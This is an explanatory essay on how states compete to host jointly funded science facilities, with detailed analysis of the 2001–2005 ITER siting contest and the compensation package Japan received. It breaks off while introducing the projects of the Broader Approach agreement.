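# Choosing a host for jointly funded science facilities: the ITER contest, Japan's compensation and the siting of shared AI research

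## What a host gains, what it pays and why states compete

Some scientific instruments, such as particle accelerators, large telescopes, fusion reactors and now supercomputers, cost more than any one government wants to spend. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*, the next generation of such machines will cost more than a single country is likely to pay, unless the machine directly affects its economy or national security. States therefore share the cost, and they can also share the data, the running time and the seats on the governing council. But the machine usually has to stand in one place, and states compete to host it, sometimes for years. Governments that wanted to jointly fund an AI safety institute or a large cluster of AI processors would also have to choose where to put it.

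The best-known contest concerned ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. At the end of 2003, two of the project's six partners wanted to host it. The European Union offered Cadarache, in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho. Russia and China backed the French site, while South Korea and the United States backed the Japanese one. ESFRI, the forum in which European governments plan joint research facilities, describes this even split in its review of past siting decisions, *How to identify, to compare and to choose the best sites* (2009). Experts from the ITER parties had already visited the candidate sites and concluded that the reactor could work at any of them, so the partners could not settle the choice on engineering grounds.

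### The terms

The *host state* is the country where a facility stands and whose laws apply there. The *host party* is the member that has the host's duties under the treaty. ITER's host state is France, and its host party is Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), through which the EU takes part.

Members contribute cash or *in-kind contributions*, which are components, staff or services delivered in place of money, such as magnets made in a member's own factories and shipped to the site. *Fair return* (often *juste retour*) is the rule or expectation that a member's industry receives contracts in proportion to what the member contributes. *Public procurement in Big Science* (Bastianin and Del Bo, 2020) describes how the European Space Agency applies it strictly. If a country pays 10% of the budget, its firms should win about 9.8% of the weighted value of contracts.

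A *side payment* is money, contracts, posts or a second facility that a rival bidder receives for accepting the site. In 1984, for example, France and Germany agreed to build the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), an X-ray source, in Grenoble, and Germany got a European wind tunnel in return. The *host premium* is how much more a member pays as host than it would have paid as an ordinary member. If a country pays €250 million as host but would otherwise have paid €100 million, its premium is €150 million.

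### What comes with the site

Members of a jointly funded facility benefit considerably even without hosting it. *International subscriptions*, a page from Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, lists access to instruments that no single country could develop, leadership opportunities and an international reputation. A government that bids to host is therefore paying for benefits that membership alone does not bring.

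Most of what a host gains is local spending and prestige. Construction provides years of work on the site, and the staff rent houses and send their children to school nearby. Domestic firms also expect to find it easier to sell to a nearby laboratory. *The societal footprint of big science*, by Horlings, Gurney and colleagues, summarises a 2008 British government study on this point. Firms believed that foreign facilities favour their own national suppliers, and a nearby firm can talk to the engineers while they are still writing the specification, do maintenance more cheaply and spend less on transporting heavy parts. The prestige at stake grows as more senior politicians get involved. ESFRI found that the early involvement of top politicians complicated the contest over the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility that eventually went to Sweden, for this reason.

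Tax revenue is a smaller gain for the host than it appears, because bidders offer to waive much of it. The OECD runs site competitions for smaller international bodies through its science forum, and its experts consider tax-exempt status as one of the incentives when they judge a bid.

The host state's law determines what counts as a nuclear installation, what a builder may construct and what must happen when the machine closes. ITER needs a full nuclear licence, so a regulator in the host state has power over the timetable that no other partner has. But the host state must also answer to its own citizens if something goes wrong.

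The questionnaire that ESFRI sent to the three bidders for the neutron source shows fairly well what a host takes on. It covered land ownership, expropriation law, access for heavy equipment, electricity and water, international schools, emissions, insurance, waste disposal and the cost of dismantling. Local opposition can arise over almost any of these. Bidders seldom mention that an international organisation paying international salaries causes problems for a nearby national institute in the same field. The existing French laboratory at Cadarache lost money and people to ITER, and the Culham laboratory in England shrank beside JET, an earlier European fusion machine.

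### Why no treaty states the host premium

The premium is the difference between what the host pays and what it would have paid had the machine gone elsewhere. A treaty or founding agreement can specify the first amount, but nobody observes the second, and governments have good reason to misstate it while they bargain.

Canada may have been willing to contribute to ITER only as its host. It offered a site at Clarington, which some insiders thought the best of the four, but would not contribute what the partners asked. When it withdrew the site in December 2003, it also left the negotiations. Had Canada won, its whole contribution might have counted as a premium for hosting.

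France, which got the X-ray source, and Germany, which got the wind tunnel, together took on 68% of the ESRF's construction cost. Both were large economies that would have paid a good deal in any case, so calculating a French host premium from their combined share requires a further assumption.

Three assumptions are easy to make, and a hypothetical example shows how much their results differ. Suppose six members build a facility for €600 million and the host pays €250 million of it.

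Under equal shares, each member would have paid €100 million, so the premium is €150 million. Equal shares make the calculation simple, but they are hard to justify as a baseline when the members differ in size, because a large country would expect to pay more than a small one wherever the machine was built.

If shares were set by national income, a host with 30% of the members' combined income would have paid €180 million, and the premium would fall to €70 million. This method accounts better for size, but it doesn't account for how much each country wants the science. A rich state with few physicists in the field might have joined for a token sum or stayed out. The method also fits badly where the partners set a minimum share, as they did for ITER, which required each party to contribute at least 10%.

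The last yardstick is the host's share of running costs. Once a machine operates, members have a reason to pay according to how much they use it, so this share may be closer to what the host thinks the science is worth. If our host pays 20% of the running costs, the same share of construction would be €120 million and the premium €130 million. But spending on salaries and electricity also goes largely into the local economy, so partners can ask the host to pay extra towards running costs too. If the host does, its share already includes a premium, and this method understates the total premium.

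The same accounts can therefore give a figure of €70 million, €130 million or €150 million. All three leave out whatever the host provides outside the shared budget, such as an access road built by the region, which is also a cost of hosting. ESFRI asked bidders in its questionnaire to separate site-dependent costs from other costs, and to state what their national and regional governments had promised in addition.

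### How much of the money stays nearby

The best contract records come from CERN, the particle physics laboratory that straddles the border between its two host states, France and Switzerland. According to figures that Bastianin and Del Bo cite, France paid 17% of the budget in 1992 and received 33% of the orders by value, while Switzerland paid 4% and received 24%.

For CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, the same authors studied 541 firms that registered as possible suppliers between 1997 and 2007. French and Swiss firms made up 47% of those that won at least one order and 16% of those that won none. After the authors controlled for firm size, sector, technical level and number of applications, French and Swiss firms still had nearly five times the odds of success. The study did not measure the value of the orders, and it could not separate favouritism from the convenience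 of a nearby supplier who speaks the language. The hosts had this advantage even though CERN's purchasing rules favour firms from countries with a low return. CERN can restrict a tender to such firms, and it can let one match the lowest bid if its own price is within 20%.

CERN tracks the result with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of contracts divided by its share of the budget. A value of 1 means exact proportion. Unnervik (2023) presented these values for 2019 to 2022:

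| Member | Supplies (target 1.0) | Services (target 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (host) | 5.06 | 9.89 |
| France (host) | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| Austria | 1.31 | 0.10 |
| Germany | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Spain | 0.71 | 1.33 |

The coefficients exaggerate Switzerland's lead over France because Switzerland pays a smaller share of the budget. In 1992 Switzerland's share of orders exceeded its share of the budget by 20 percentage points and France's by 16, which is much closer than coefficients of 6 and 2 suggest. According to CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, a service is credited to the country where the contractor performs it. If the same rule applied in earlier years, cleaning or maintenance on the site counted toward a host's return regardless of who owned the firm. In supplies, France did slightly worse than Austria, which is not a host.

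The other members still receive something despite the hosts' surplus. CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* puts that year's spending at 633 million Swiss francs and lists only two member states, counting both hosts and non-hosts, with an average coefficient below 0.4 over four years.

 A country can clear that floor, in other words, without having the site.

A country also may not keep all the income from a contract its firms win. A Geneva firm, for example, may buy most of the parts abroad. *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (2026), a study by the Austrian institute WIFO, traces spending through these supply chains from 1999 to 2024. Firms from member, associate and observer states won 98% of the contracts, but WIFO estimates that 13% of the value added arose in non-member countries, especially China. The host states still kept a comparatively high share of the value added.

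The cleanest evidence of the gain to science comes from a contest within one country. Britain planned to build the Diamond Light Source, another X-ray facility, at Daresbury in Cheshire, but in 2000 chose Harwell near Oxford instead. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, used Daresbury to estimate what would have happened at Harwell without the facility. Their summary, *Where top science gets done*, puts the gain at about 11% more papers from scientists within 25 kilometres over 2000 to 2010. Some of the extra papers did not use Diamond. Most of the increase came from new scientists in the area rather than existing ones who had moved. The study measures papers, not the jobs and wages a finance ministry would want to know about.

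The figures that finance ministries get are usually multipliers. To calculate one, an analyst applies a table of what each industry buys from the others to a facility's spending and staff, then adds what employees spend from their wages. *Big Science and Innovation* (Simmonds, Kraemer-Mbula and colleagues, 2013) found that such studies typically report multipliers between 2 and 3, so that £1 million of public money appears to generate another £2 million or £3 million. None of the studies subtracted activity that would have happened anyway or estimated what the same money would have done elsewhere. Spending on a hospital would also produce a multiplier, since hospitals have suppliers and employees too, so a multiplier of this kind is very little help in deciding whether to bid for a reactor.

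The reported economic impact of the Daresbury campus in 2014/15 depends on which figure is taken from a single study. STFC, the British research council that commissioned the study, gives a net impact of £70 million in *Sci-Tech Daresbury Campus impact study*. UKSPA, the science parks' association, puts the larger figure in its headline, *Sci-Tech Daresbury brings £163 million boost to UK economy*.

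An older literature review by Horlings and colleagues found no direct evidence that large facilities attract talent or bring wider economic and social benefits to the surrounding area. The Diamond result weakens the conclusion about talent. The conclusion about wider benefits mostly stands, and it is compatible with the CERN figures. Host-country firms win a lot of orders, but the knowledge and reputation that suppliers gain from the work usually do not stay near the site. A government that counts contracts at face value will therefore bid too much, because most of a contract's value pays for labour and materials that had other uses.

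### How contests end

Governments still bid to host, and some of them must lose. ESFRI warns that "losers never forget" and advises negotiators to discuss compensation from the start, because a deal becomes very difficult once one country feels it has lost.

Sometimes one bidder wins by offering more money or gathering more allies. Sweden won the neutron source in 2009 with commitments from its Nordic neighbours and support from Germany, after talks on compensating Spain and Hungary had failed. In other cases the loser accepts compensation, as Germany did over the wind tunnel and Japan did over ITER.

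Partners can also split a facility between sites. European planners first intended to build the Extreme Light Infrastructure, a laser project, at a single site. By 2009 they were considering three, and ESFRI acknowledged that financial and political reasons outweighed technical ones. Hungary's NRDI Office lists the country as a host in the resulting organisation, with a membership fee of €16.3 million for 2022.

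An existing site can make the contest unnecessary. CERN put the Large Hadron Collider in the tunnel of its previous accelerator, although it still had to dig new caverns for the detectors. Partners do not always choose to reuse a site. In 1981 the planners of the ESRF studied whether another CERN tunnel could house their machine, but the assembly of the European Science Foundation, which was then steering the project, rejected the idea.

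A host can also lose its money if the project is cancelled. The United States stopped building its Superconducting Super Collider when it was 20% complete, after the estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $11 billion. By then the Department of Energy and the state of Texas, where the tunnel was, had spent $2 billion.

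## Cadarache against Rokkasho: the ITER contest, 2001 to 2005

ITER is a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at about 100 million degrees so that their nuclei fuse. Physics World's *Europe beats Japan to ITER prize* (2005) gives its design output as 500 megawatts, from a plasma with more than five times the volume of the one in JET, then the world's biggest tokamak. ITER's designers want to show that fusion can release ten times the energy used to heat the plasma, which would justify building a demonstration power plant next. ITER itself will not generate electricity. The European Commission (2003) estimated that it would cost €4.7 billion to build over ten years and about as much again to run for twenty. Countries could choose whether to build earlier fusion machines alone or together, and European countries had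 built JET jointly. In Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004), Gyung-Su Lee, the head of South Korea's fusion research centre, said that the world could build only one machine like ITER, so governments had to pool their money.

### Four sites

In early 2001 ITER's design was almost finished, but nobody had proposed a site. That April a group of Canadian industrialists and academics offered one at Clarington, Ontario, next to the Darlington nuclear power station. The ITER Organization's anniversary article *28 June 2005* (2015) credits the Canadians with starting the contest. Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia began formal negotiations in November 2001.

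Two European countries wanted to host the reactor. France proposed Cadarache, a large nuclear research centre north of Marseille, and in April 2002 Spain formally offered Vandellòs, on the coast south of Tarragona. A month later the Japanese cabinet chose Rokkasho, a village in Aomori prefecture, about 600 km north of Tokyo. Japan's science policy council had required that the money come out of the existing nuclear research budget and that each party's share reflect the size of its economy.

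Of the four negotiating parties, only Russia had not proposed a site. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)240* (2006), China and the United States joined the talks in February 2003 and South Korea in June. All three later took sides in the contest. The United States had been a partner before, but had left in 1998 over the project's cost and management.

By the time they joined, experts from the existing parties had already inspected all four sites. Their checklist included soil, cooling water, power supply, medical care in English and jobs for spouses. Toshihide Tsunematsu, who ran fusion research at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces their findings in *Experience of ITER Project and Site Selection*. Clarington could receive tritium without moving it across public land, but the Canadian offer might have left the partners paying for site preparation,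 which a host normally covers. A railway line cut the Vandellòs site in two. Cadarache was a long way from a dock and needed road works. Rokkasho had a large dock and excellent ground, but its electricity was expensive. None of these drawbacks ruled out a site, and the negotiators approved the experts' report in February 2003.

### Europe chooses first

The EU had two candidate sites, Cadarache and Vandellòs, and risked splitting its support between them. In May 2003 most member governments agreed to back a single site, and the Commission asked a group led by Sir David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, to compare the two.

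The ITER Site Analysis Group (2003) found no significant difference between Cadarache and Vandellòs in geology, transport, industry, licensing or public acceptance. It found that Vandellòs would be cheaper, but that Cadarache's existing laboratory would reduce the risk of delay, since its engineers could help if something went wrong during construction.

Estimates of how much cheaper the Spanish site would be depended on who had paid for them. A study for the French government put the difference at €34 million, and one for the Spanish government at €274 million. Both figures covered only the part of construction that the host party would pay for alone. Studies for the European fusion programme put the difference at €127 million to €152 million. King's group thought that neither government's figure was likely to be right. It also expected cost differences in the jointly funded part to matter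 less, because each partner would make its own components wherever the reactor stood. Choosing Spain would therefore have saved Europe some money, but it would have given Japan or Russia little reason to prefer a European site.

The two governments also planned to raise the money differently. Spain promised new funds on top of a growing research budget, and its parliament had endorsed the bid by 284 votes to 5. France would take its share from existing research spending, ask regional governments to pay half of it, and close Tore Supra, the tokamak already running at Cadarache. King's group reported these differences but did not choose between the sites, and judged that either could win the international contest.

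Ministers were due to choose Europe's candidate site in September 2003 but did not agree until 26 November, when they unanimously chose Cadarache. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *Council reaches a unanimous decision on Europe's ITER candidate site* that the Italian presidency and the Commission had worked intensely to reach a consensus so that ministers could avoid a divisive vote. As compensation, Spain received the headquarters, in Barcelona, of the agency that would supply Europe's components for ITER. This added little expense, because Europe would have needed the agency and an office for it wherever ITER was built.

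The Canadian consortium withdrew the following month for lack of government backing, and two sites remained.

### Three against three

Ministers from the six remaining parties met at Reston, Virginia, on 20 December 2003, expecting to choose a site. China and Russia supported the European site, Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported the Japanese one, Rokkasho, and no party changed its position. In their closing statement, the ministers said both sites were so excellent that they needed to evaluate them further.

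Barry Barish, an American physicist who was then helping to plan a linear collider, another global project, thought the parties had waited too long to choose a site. He told Physics Today that they had already agreed on almost everything else, so they had very little left to trade. Europe had also misjudged Japan. A year before the deadlock, someone involved in the European negotiations had told the magazine that Japan would not defend its site "up to the last" and did not seem ready to spend much on it. The same person later said that Japan's attitude had changed substantially since the Americans began pushing it.

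The official American reason for backing Rokkasho was technical. On 9 January 2004 the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced in Tokyo that his government strongly supported the site. Agence Europe's *US public support for Japanese ITER reactor* (2004) reports him as saying that Japan had the technically superior site and was well placed to receive very large components. Later that month President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, told reporters that the preference rested on a preliminary assessment and could change.

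Many Europeans didn't believe the official reason for American support of Rokkasho. France had opposed the invasion of Iraq the year before, and Japan had supported it. The New York Times (2004) reported that the French press treated the American position on ITER as Japan's reward. New Scientist (2004) reported that others suspected the United States wanted Japanese help with the linear collider. Some scientists had a related theory that the United States would have a better chance of hosting the collider if Japan already had ITER, since a region paying for one giant machine might not be able to afford another.

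These are the inferences of observers and rivals, and no American official confirmed any of them. The historian McCray (2010) includes the politics of the years after September 2001 among the things that shaped ITER, sometimes beyond the researchers' control, so it would be odd to dismiss the Iraq war altogether. But the war does less to explain why Japan's other supporters favoured Rokkasho. Lee said that South Korean researchers preferred it by a "slim margin", and that Koreans share more cultural background with the Japanese than with Europeans. Some observers thought it was Japan's turn, since Europe already had CERN and the United States had a leading role in the International Space Station.

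The only account of China's view is second-hand. European supporters of Cadarache claimed that both China and the United States were worried about earthquakes at Rokkasho, according to Science's *Compromise Deal Hinges on a Graceful Runner-Up* (2004).

### Could the engineers have settled it?

After Reston the partners sent Europe and Japan some thirty technical questions. At a meeting in Vienna on 21 February 2004 they asked experts to compare the answers under nine headings, which the IAEA's *Common Message from Second Preparatory Meeting for Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2004) lists. The main points of comparison were these:

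| | Cadarache | Rokkasho |
|---|---|---|
| Port | About 95 km away; roads need upgrading | Next to the site, on an existing road |
| Earthquakes | Slight to moderate risk; limestone bedrock | Moderate risk; excellent ground |
| Electricity | No specific concern in the joint assessment | Relatively high price |
| Nearby facilities | Over 3,500 specialists, more than 400 of them in fusion | Nuclear fuel and waste plants |
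| Living conditions | Established international community | Remote, with a snowy climate |

Japan's best argument was Rokkasho's port. Alejaldre, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), who chaired the main European fusion committees, replied for Europe in *A world-wide collaboration based on ITER in Cadarache*. They argued that the route from the harbour at Fos mostly needed changes to existing roads and bridges, and that convoys had already carried comparable loads between Bordeaux and Toulouse for the assembly of the Airbus A380. The largest magnet coils were too big and fragile to move by road, so workers would have to make them at Cadarache. This was not a serious handicap, because ITER's engineers had included buildings for making the coils in their standard site plan, which they drew up before anyone knew where the reactor would go.

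Europe's argument about earthquakes was also weaker than it looked. The IAEA newsletter reported that both sites would most likely put the main buildings on seismic isolation, and early analysis found the design acceptable at either site. The difference would probably have been in the amount and cost of reinforcing steel.

The existing laboratory at Cadarache was a better argument. The joint assessment confirmed that its staff could help from the first day of construction, an advantage King's group had also valued. Alejaldre and colleagues cited Tore Supra as evidence of how well the laboratory worked. France was planning to close Tore Supra to help pay for ITER, but this did not remove the advantage, because its staff would have been free to work on the new machine.

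Under the joint assessment, each host was expected to deal with the shortcomings of its own site, so France and Europe would have to fix the roads. But all the partners would share ITER's running costs for twenty years, and these would include expensive electricity if it were built at Rokkasho. That gave the other partners a modest reason to prefer Cadarache.

None of this could have settled the contest, because the experts had asked whether each site was good enough, and both were. To rank the sites, the partners would also have needed to agree how much each factor counted. The joint checklist, as Tsunematsu presents it, gives no weights, so each side could choose its own. Abraham emphasised the port. CORDIS's *EU prepares strategy to secure ITER for Europe* reports that Philippe Busquin, the European research commissioner, instead counted the headings and claimed that eight of the nine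 favoured Cadarache, with only transport in question.

The Vienna meeting was a fair test of whether more information could settle the choice. People close to the talks felt that Europe and Japan had both answered the technical questions adequately, according to *ITER Saga Continues* (2004), a newsletter report, but every party reportedly kept its preference. Agreeing in 2001 on how to weight the selection criteria might have helped, but three of the four negotiating parties were bidders, so the parties would probably have fought over the weights instead.

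### Raising the offers

Since neither bidder could win on the merits, both offered more money. By February 2004 each had promised to pay 48% of ITER's $5 billion construction budget if it became the host. In June Japan reportedly added 100 billion yen, about €750 million. European ministers discussed how to respond, and soon both sides were offering to pay nearly half the cost of ITER plus half the cost of a second facility, an accelerator for testing reactor materials. The higher offers made hosting more expensive without making either bidder more likely to win, because each could match the other.

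The second facility was more useful than the extra money. At Reston, ministers had asked for a study of a "broader approach" to fusion, meaning supporting projects alongside the reactor. A power plant would need materials that could survive years of neutron bombardment, and researchers also wanted a smaller tokamak for detailed experiments and a computing centre. The parties could divide these projects between them. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the director of Britain's Culham fusion laboratory, told Science that there was "a lot of extra money sloshing around". If the loser could be persuaded to keep contributing what it had promised as host, the partners would have an extra $1.5 billion to spend. He thought this was unlikely to work but worth trying.

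At first, European officials wanted the reactor at Cadarache and suggested that Rokkasho would be perfect for the materials accelerator, partly because the site was remote and the accelerator needed far fewer staff than the reactor. Japanese officials also liked the idea of splitting up the project, provided that the reactor came to Japan.

### The threat to build without Japan

The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, had suggested in early 2004 that Europe could proceed alone. There were also unconfirmed reports that Japan might build its own reactor if it lost. Europe made its threat official that autumn. After talks in Vienna on 9 November ended without agreement, the Commission asked for a new negotiating mandate, which the member governments approved on 26 November. According to *Europe prepares to go for fusion alone*, the mandate allowed the Commission to start ITER with fewer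 partners if it could not reach a deal with Japan.

Europe could probably have found most of the money to carry out its threat, though it would have lost Japan's engineers and factories. China and Russia supported Cadarache. If Europe paid the 48% it had offered and those two paid the minimum of 10% each, they would cover 68% of the construction cost, leaving about $1.6 billion to find. France said it was willing to double its contribution, according to AFP's *ITER Deal Brings A Welcome End To Divisive Talks* (2005), and European sources told Fusion Power Associates (2004), an American group that follows the field, that the EU might invite other countries, such as India. Japan's alternative was worse, because its two allies had given no sign of wanting to build a rival machine at Rokkasho.

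ITER's retrospective on the site decision (2025) describes the proposal as part threat, part real prospect, and credits it with a sobering effect. The order of events makes it hard to say how much credit it deserves. Europe had made its intentions known before November, but it had also offered Japan a "privileged partnership", with the materials centre and a smaller tokamak in Japan. Early that month, Agence Europe's *In a climate that has apparently finally calmed down negotiators will soon* reported that this offer had unblocked the talks. AFP's *Japan, US not ruling out French site for nuclear project* (2004) records a Commission spokesman saying on 9 November, more than two weeks before governments approved the mandate, that Japan and the United States no longer ruled out the French site, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the threat and the offer arrived together,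 and Japan had reason to respond to both, since refusing would have meant losing the compensation as well as the reactor.

### Settling the terms before the site

On 12 April 2005 the European and Japanese ministers responsible for ITER promised to do everything possible to reach a decision before the G8 summit in July. On 5 May their senior officials, Achilleas Mitsos and Tetsuhisa Shirakawa, reached a technical agreement in Geneva.

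The agreement set out what the host and the non-host would each pay and receive, without naming either. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan, EU reach basic agreement over ITER* (2005), the host would pay half the construction cost and pass about 57 billion yen of work to the non-host, which would also supply a fifth of the staff. If neither side knows which role it will get, each has a reason to make the non-host's package acceptable.

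In practice both sides had a good idea who would win. The same newspaper reported that Japan was preparing to give up its bid, and the French research minister said the end was in sight. Leaving out the names also allowed Japan's government to agree to generous terms for the loser before publicly admitting it had lost.

The Japanese government also wanted Aomori prefecture, where Rokkasho is located, to store spent nuclear fuel, and its energy programme depended on this. If the government openly abandoned Rokkasho, the prefecture might refuse. AFP's *Japan To Ask EU To 'Joint Host' Revolutionary Nuclear Reactor* (2005) relayed an early June report in the business daily Nihon Keizai Shimbun that Tokyo planned to avoid this by asking for the title of "joint host". South Korea, which had supported Japan throughout, unofficially objected that Japan was getting far more than the other countries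 that would not host the reactor.

The French president, Jacques Chirac, nearly made the problem worse in May when he announced, while campaigning for the EU's proposed constitution, that France was about to win. This surprised the Commission and annoyed the Japanese government. The EU then said very little for about six weeks while Japan considered its position. In the last week before the ministerial meeting, Japan told the EU that it would give way.

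On 28 June 2005 the six parties met in Moscow and agreed on Cadarache. Their *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005) finally named Euratom as host and Japan as non-host. Japan's science minister told reporters that his country had secured a status amounting to "a secondary host", which was close to the title it had wanted for Aomori. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, explained in Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) that Japan really wanted ITER to happen and that more delay would have harmed the project. Some scientists in Japan were not sorry to lose, because they had feared that hosting would take money from other fields.

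### Why nobody voted

With three parties on each side, a vote at Reston would have been a tie. One party switching sides would have produced a majority, so both camps pressed the other's supporters to switch. ITER acknowledges this and considers that a four-to-two result, though normal in politics, would have been undesirable for the project.

The parties had a practical reason to decide unanimously, even though this gave each of them a veto. They had no treaty in 2003, so a vote could not have obliged the losers to pay for anything. Most contributions were to come as components, and each partner would make different ones. If two outvoted governments had left, they would have taken at least 20% of the budget with them, and the others would have had to find new factories for the parts those two were to make.

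### What the delay cost

Eighteen months passed between the Reston and Moscow meetings, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the delay cost. Some engineering work continued. The IAEA newsletter of February 2004 shows engineers redesigning buildings, moving cable tunnels and preparing to buy equipment, but they could not complete the designs for a particular site or finish the procurement specification for its facilities. The Economist's *Fusion* (2005) therefore overstated the effect of the delay when it described work as at a standstill throughout.

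The clearest financial effect of the dispute came in June 2005, when a US Senate committee cut $28 million from the American ITER budget for the coming year. It complained that there was still no site and doubted that the energy department could spend the full amount. AIP's *ITER Siting Decision Clears One Important Obstacle in Congress* (2005) shows that the committee raised funding for domestic fusion research by the same sum, so the field as a whole lost no money. The committee also promised to reconsider the cut if the partners chose a site. Raymond Orbach, the senior American official at the Moscow meeting, admitted he had worried that Congress would come to see the dispute as unresolvable.

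Even how long the dispute delayed the project is uncertain. When the partners agreed on Cadarache, they still had to settle procurement, management and oversight, and they did not sign the treaty until 21 November 2006, almost 17 months later. The dispute may have delayed the project by the full year and a half if it kept them from finishing that work sooner, but the delay was shorter if they could have done little of the work any faster.

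## What Japan received: the 2005 Joint Paper and the Broader Approach

*The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005), a two-page paper by Japan and the European Union, sets out the terms on which Japan gave up the ITER site. Ministers attached it to their Moscow declaration, and the parties call it the Joint Paper. It combined a written proposal Japan had made the previous September with the "privileged partnership" the EU had offered in November.

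### The clauses one by one

Euratom agreed to pay 50% of the estimated construction cost, plus the whole cost of preparing the site. Japan would pay 10%, the same as each of the other partners, but Japanese industry would supply 20% of ITER's components. The Japanese government would pay for half of these as its in-kind contribution, and Euratom would pay for the rest by ordering from Japanese firms parts that it would otherwise have ordered in Europe.

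The negotiators set this transfer at 302.1 thousand ITER units of account, the project's currency for pricing components, using the cost estimates in ITER's final design report. The two sides would choose the components together, following Japan's wishes as long as the project still ran smoothly. Japan could therefore ask for the parts that its firms most wanted to learn to make. Euratom also had to follow European rules on public spending, which could be awkward when it reserved orders for firms from one country outside Europe.

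The staffing clause worked the same way. The host was due to provide half of the ITER Organization's staff. Euratom gave Japan 10% of all posts from its own half, which left Europe with 40% and Japan with 20%.

Euratom also promised to support a "suitably qualified" Japanese candidate for director-general. Physics Today reported this as an endorsement of whomever Japan chose, which slightly overstates the promise. The promise did not bind the other four partners, but ITER's first two directors-general, Kaname Ikeda and Osamu Motojima, were both Japanese.

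The Joint Paper says some headquarters functions would take place in Japan, but its only example is "a significant number" of the meetings of the ITER Council, the project's governing body. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the headquarters went to Cadarache along with the reactor, so this clause brought Japan meetings and very few permanent jobs.

Euratom accepted voting weights on the council that kept it from dominating. This protected every other partner from the host, and Japan gained no more from it than South Korea did.

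The largest item was the Broader Approach, under which Euratom and Japan would each contribute 49 billion yen (€339 million) to joint fusion projects in Japan while ITER was being built. Japan would choose the projects from a list that workshops of all six parties had produced in January 2004. The list included the materials facility, the smaller tokamak and the computing centre that researchers had wanted, along with centres for remote experiments and for coordinating power plant design. Japan could propose projects that weren't on the list, but Euratom would have to agree to them.

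The last clause concerned DEMO, the demonstration power plant that would follow ITER. If countries built DEMO together, Euratom would support Japan's bid to host it.

### One sum, three figures

Sources give three different figures for the Broader Approach contribution. The Joint Paper gives 49 billion yen from each side. The Commission's 2006 memoranda, including its proposal to approve the Broader Approach treaty, give 46 billion yen for the same €339 million. Physics Today printed "$49 billion", which is an error for yen, since the magazine converted the figure to about $440 million in brackets and the entire reactor was expected to cost roughly $5 billion.

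The discrepancy between the two yen figures is harder to explain. The Joint Paper's 49 billion yen implies an exchange rate of 144.5 yen to the euro, and the Commission's 46 billion implies 135.7. A year earlier, reports had converted Japan's extra offer of 100 billion yen into about €750 million, a rate of 133. The Commission's figure therefore looks like the better conversion, and the error may be in the Joint Paper. The difference could have mattered slightly, because a footnote makes the yen the reference currency for the final calculation, and 3 billion yen was worth a little over €20 million. Still, 49 billion is the figure the ministers attached to their declaration.

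### What the package was worth to Japan

Adding everything up at face value exaggerates what Japan gained. Free equipment can be worth its full price to the recipient, but an order is worth little more than the profit on it.

Euratom's €339 million is the closest thing to cash in the package, though Europe delivered most of it as equipment and staff. Japan's matching €339 million isn't a gain, since Japan paid it. The equipment was worth its full price to Japan only if Japan would otherwise have bought all of it. The low estimate in the table below counts half, because European scientists share the results and some of the running time.

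The Yomiuri Shimbun valued the transferred contracts at 57 billion yen, or about €400 million (€394 million at the Joint Paper's exchange rate and €420 million at the Commission's). A tenth of the Commission's €4.7 billion construction estimate gives €470 million, which is probably too high because construction involves more than buying components. The table is based on the assumptions that suppliers keep 5% to 10% of the revenue as profit and that their engineers and machines would otherwise have had other work.

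The posts are difficult to price. If the ITER Organization employed 600 people, an extra 10% would give Japan 60 more posts. At €100,000 a year each, the salaries would total €60 million over ten years. But the engineers who took them would have earned a salary at home too, so most of the gain is experience and some influence over the project.

Europe's promise to support Japan as host of DEMO had value only if countries built DEMO jointly and the support improved Japan's chance of getting the site. Suppose that hosting was worth €500 million to Japan, that there was a 25% chance of a joint project, and that European support raised Japan's chance of getting the site by 20 percentage points. The promise would have been worth €500 million × 0.25 × 0.20, or €25 million. All three inputs are guesses, but any plausible set gives a small number, because the value of hosting is multiplied by two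 fractions.

| | Face value | Rough gain to Japan | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and equipment (Broader Approach) | €339 million | €170–339 million | Japan would have bought between half and all of it |
| Contracts | About €400 million of revenue | €20–40 million | Profit of 5–10% |
| Posts | About 60 posts | Not priced | Staff of 600; recruits had other jobs |
| Promises (mainly DEMO) | None | €0–25 million | Joint DEMO unlikely but possible |
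| Total | About €740 million | About €190–400 million | |

On these assumptions, Japan gained between a quarter and a little over half of the face value. More than four-fifths of the gain came from the Broader Approach. The extra contracts added very little, although they sound like the most generous part of the deal.

The package also cost Euratom less than its face value. Euratom had to buy the components anyway, so moving orders to Japan took work from European firms but didn't necessarily add to Europe's bill. Giving up posts didn't necessarily add to it either. The Broader Approach was the only large new expense, and Europe spent much of that money at home. According to Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER, national laboratories in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain volunteered to do most of the European work.

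Losing the contest also saved Japan almost €1.8 billion on the Commission's estimate, more than twice the face value of the whole package. Japan had offered to pay 48% of the construction cost as host, and now it owed 10%. This saving wasn't compensation, because Japan gave up the reactor's site in exchange for it. But a finance ministry that doubted the local benefits of a reactor could reasonably have preferred not to host it.

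### How the Broader Approach works

Japan and Euratom turned the funding clause into a treaty. The foreign minister, Taro Aso, and the EU's ambassador in Tokyo, Hugh Richardson, signed it on 5 February 2007, as ITER's *Broader Approach agreement signed* reports, and it came into force that June. The Government of Japan and Euratom's *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* covers three projects:

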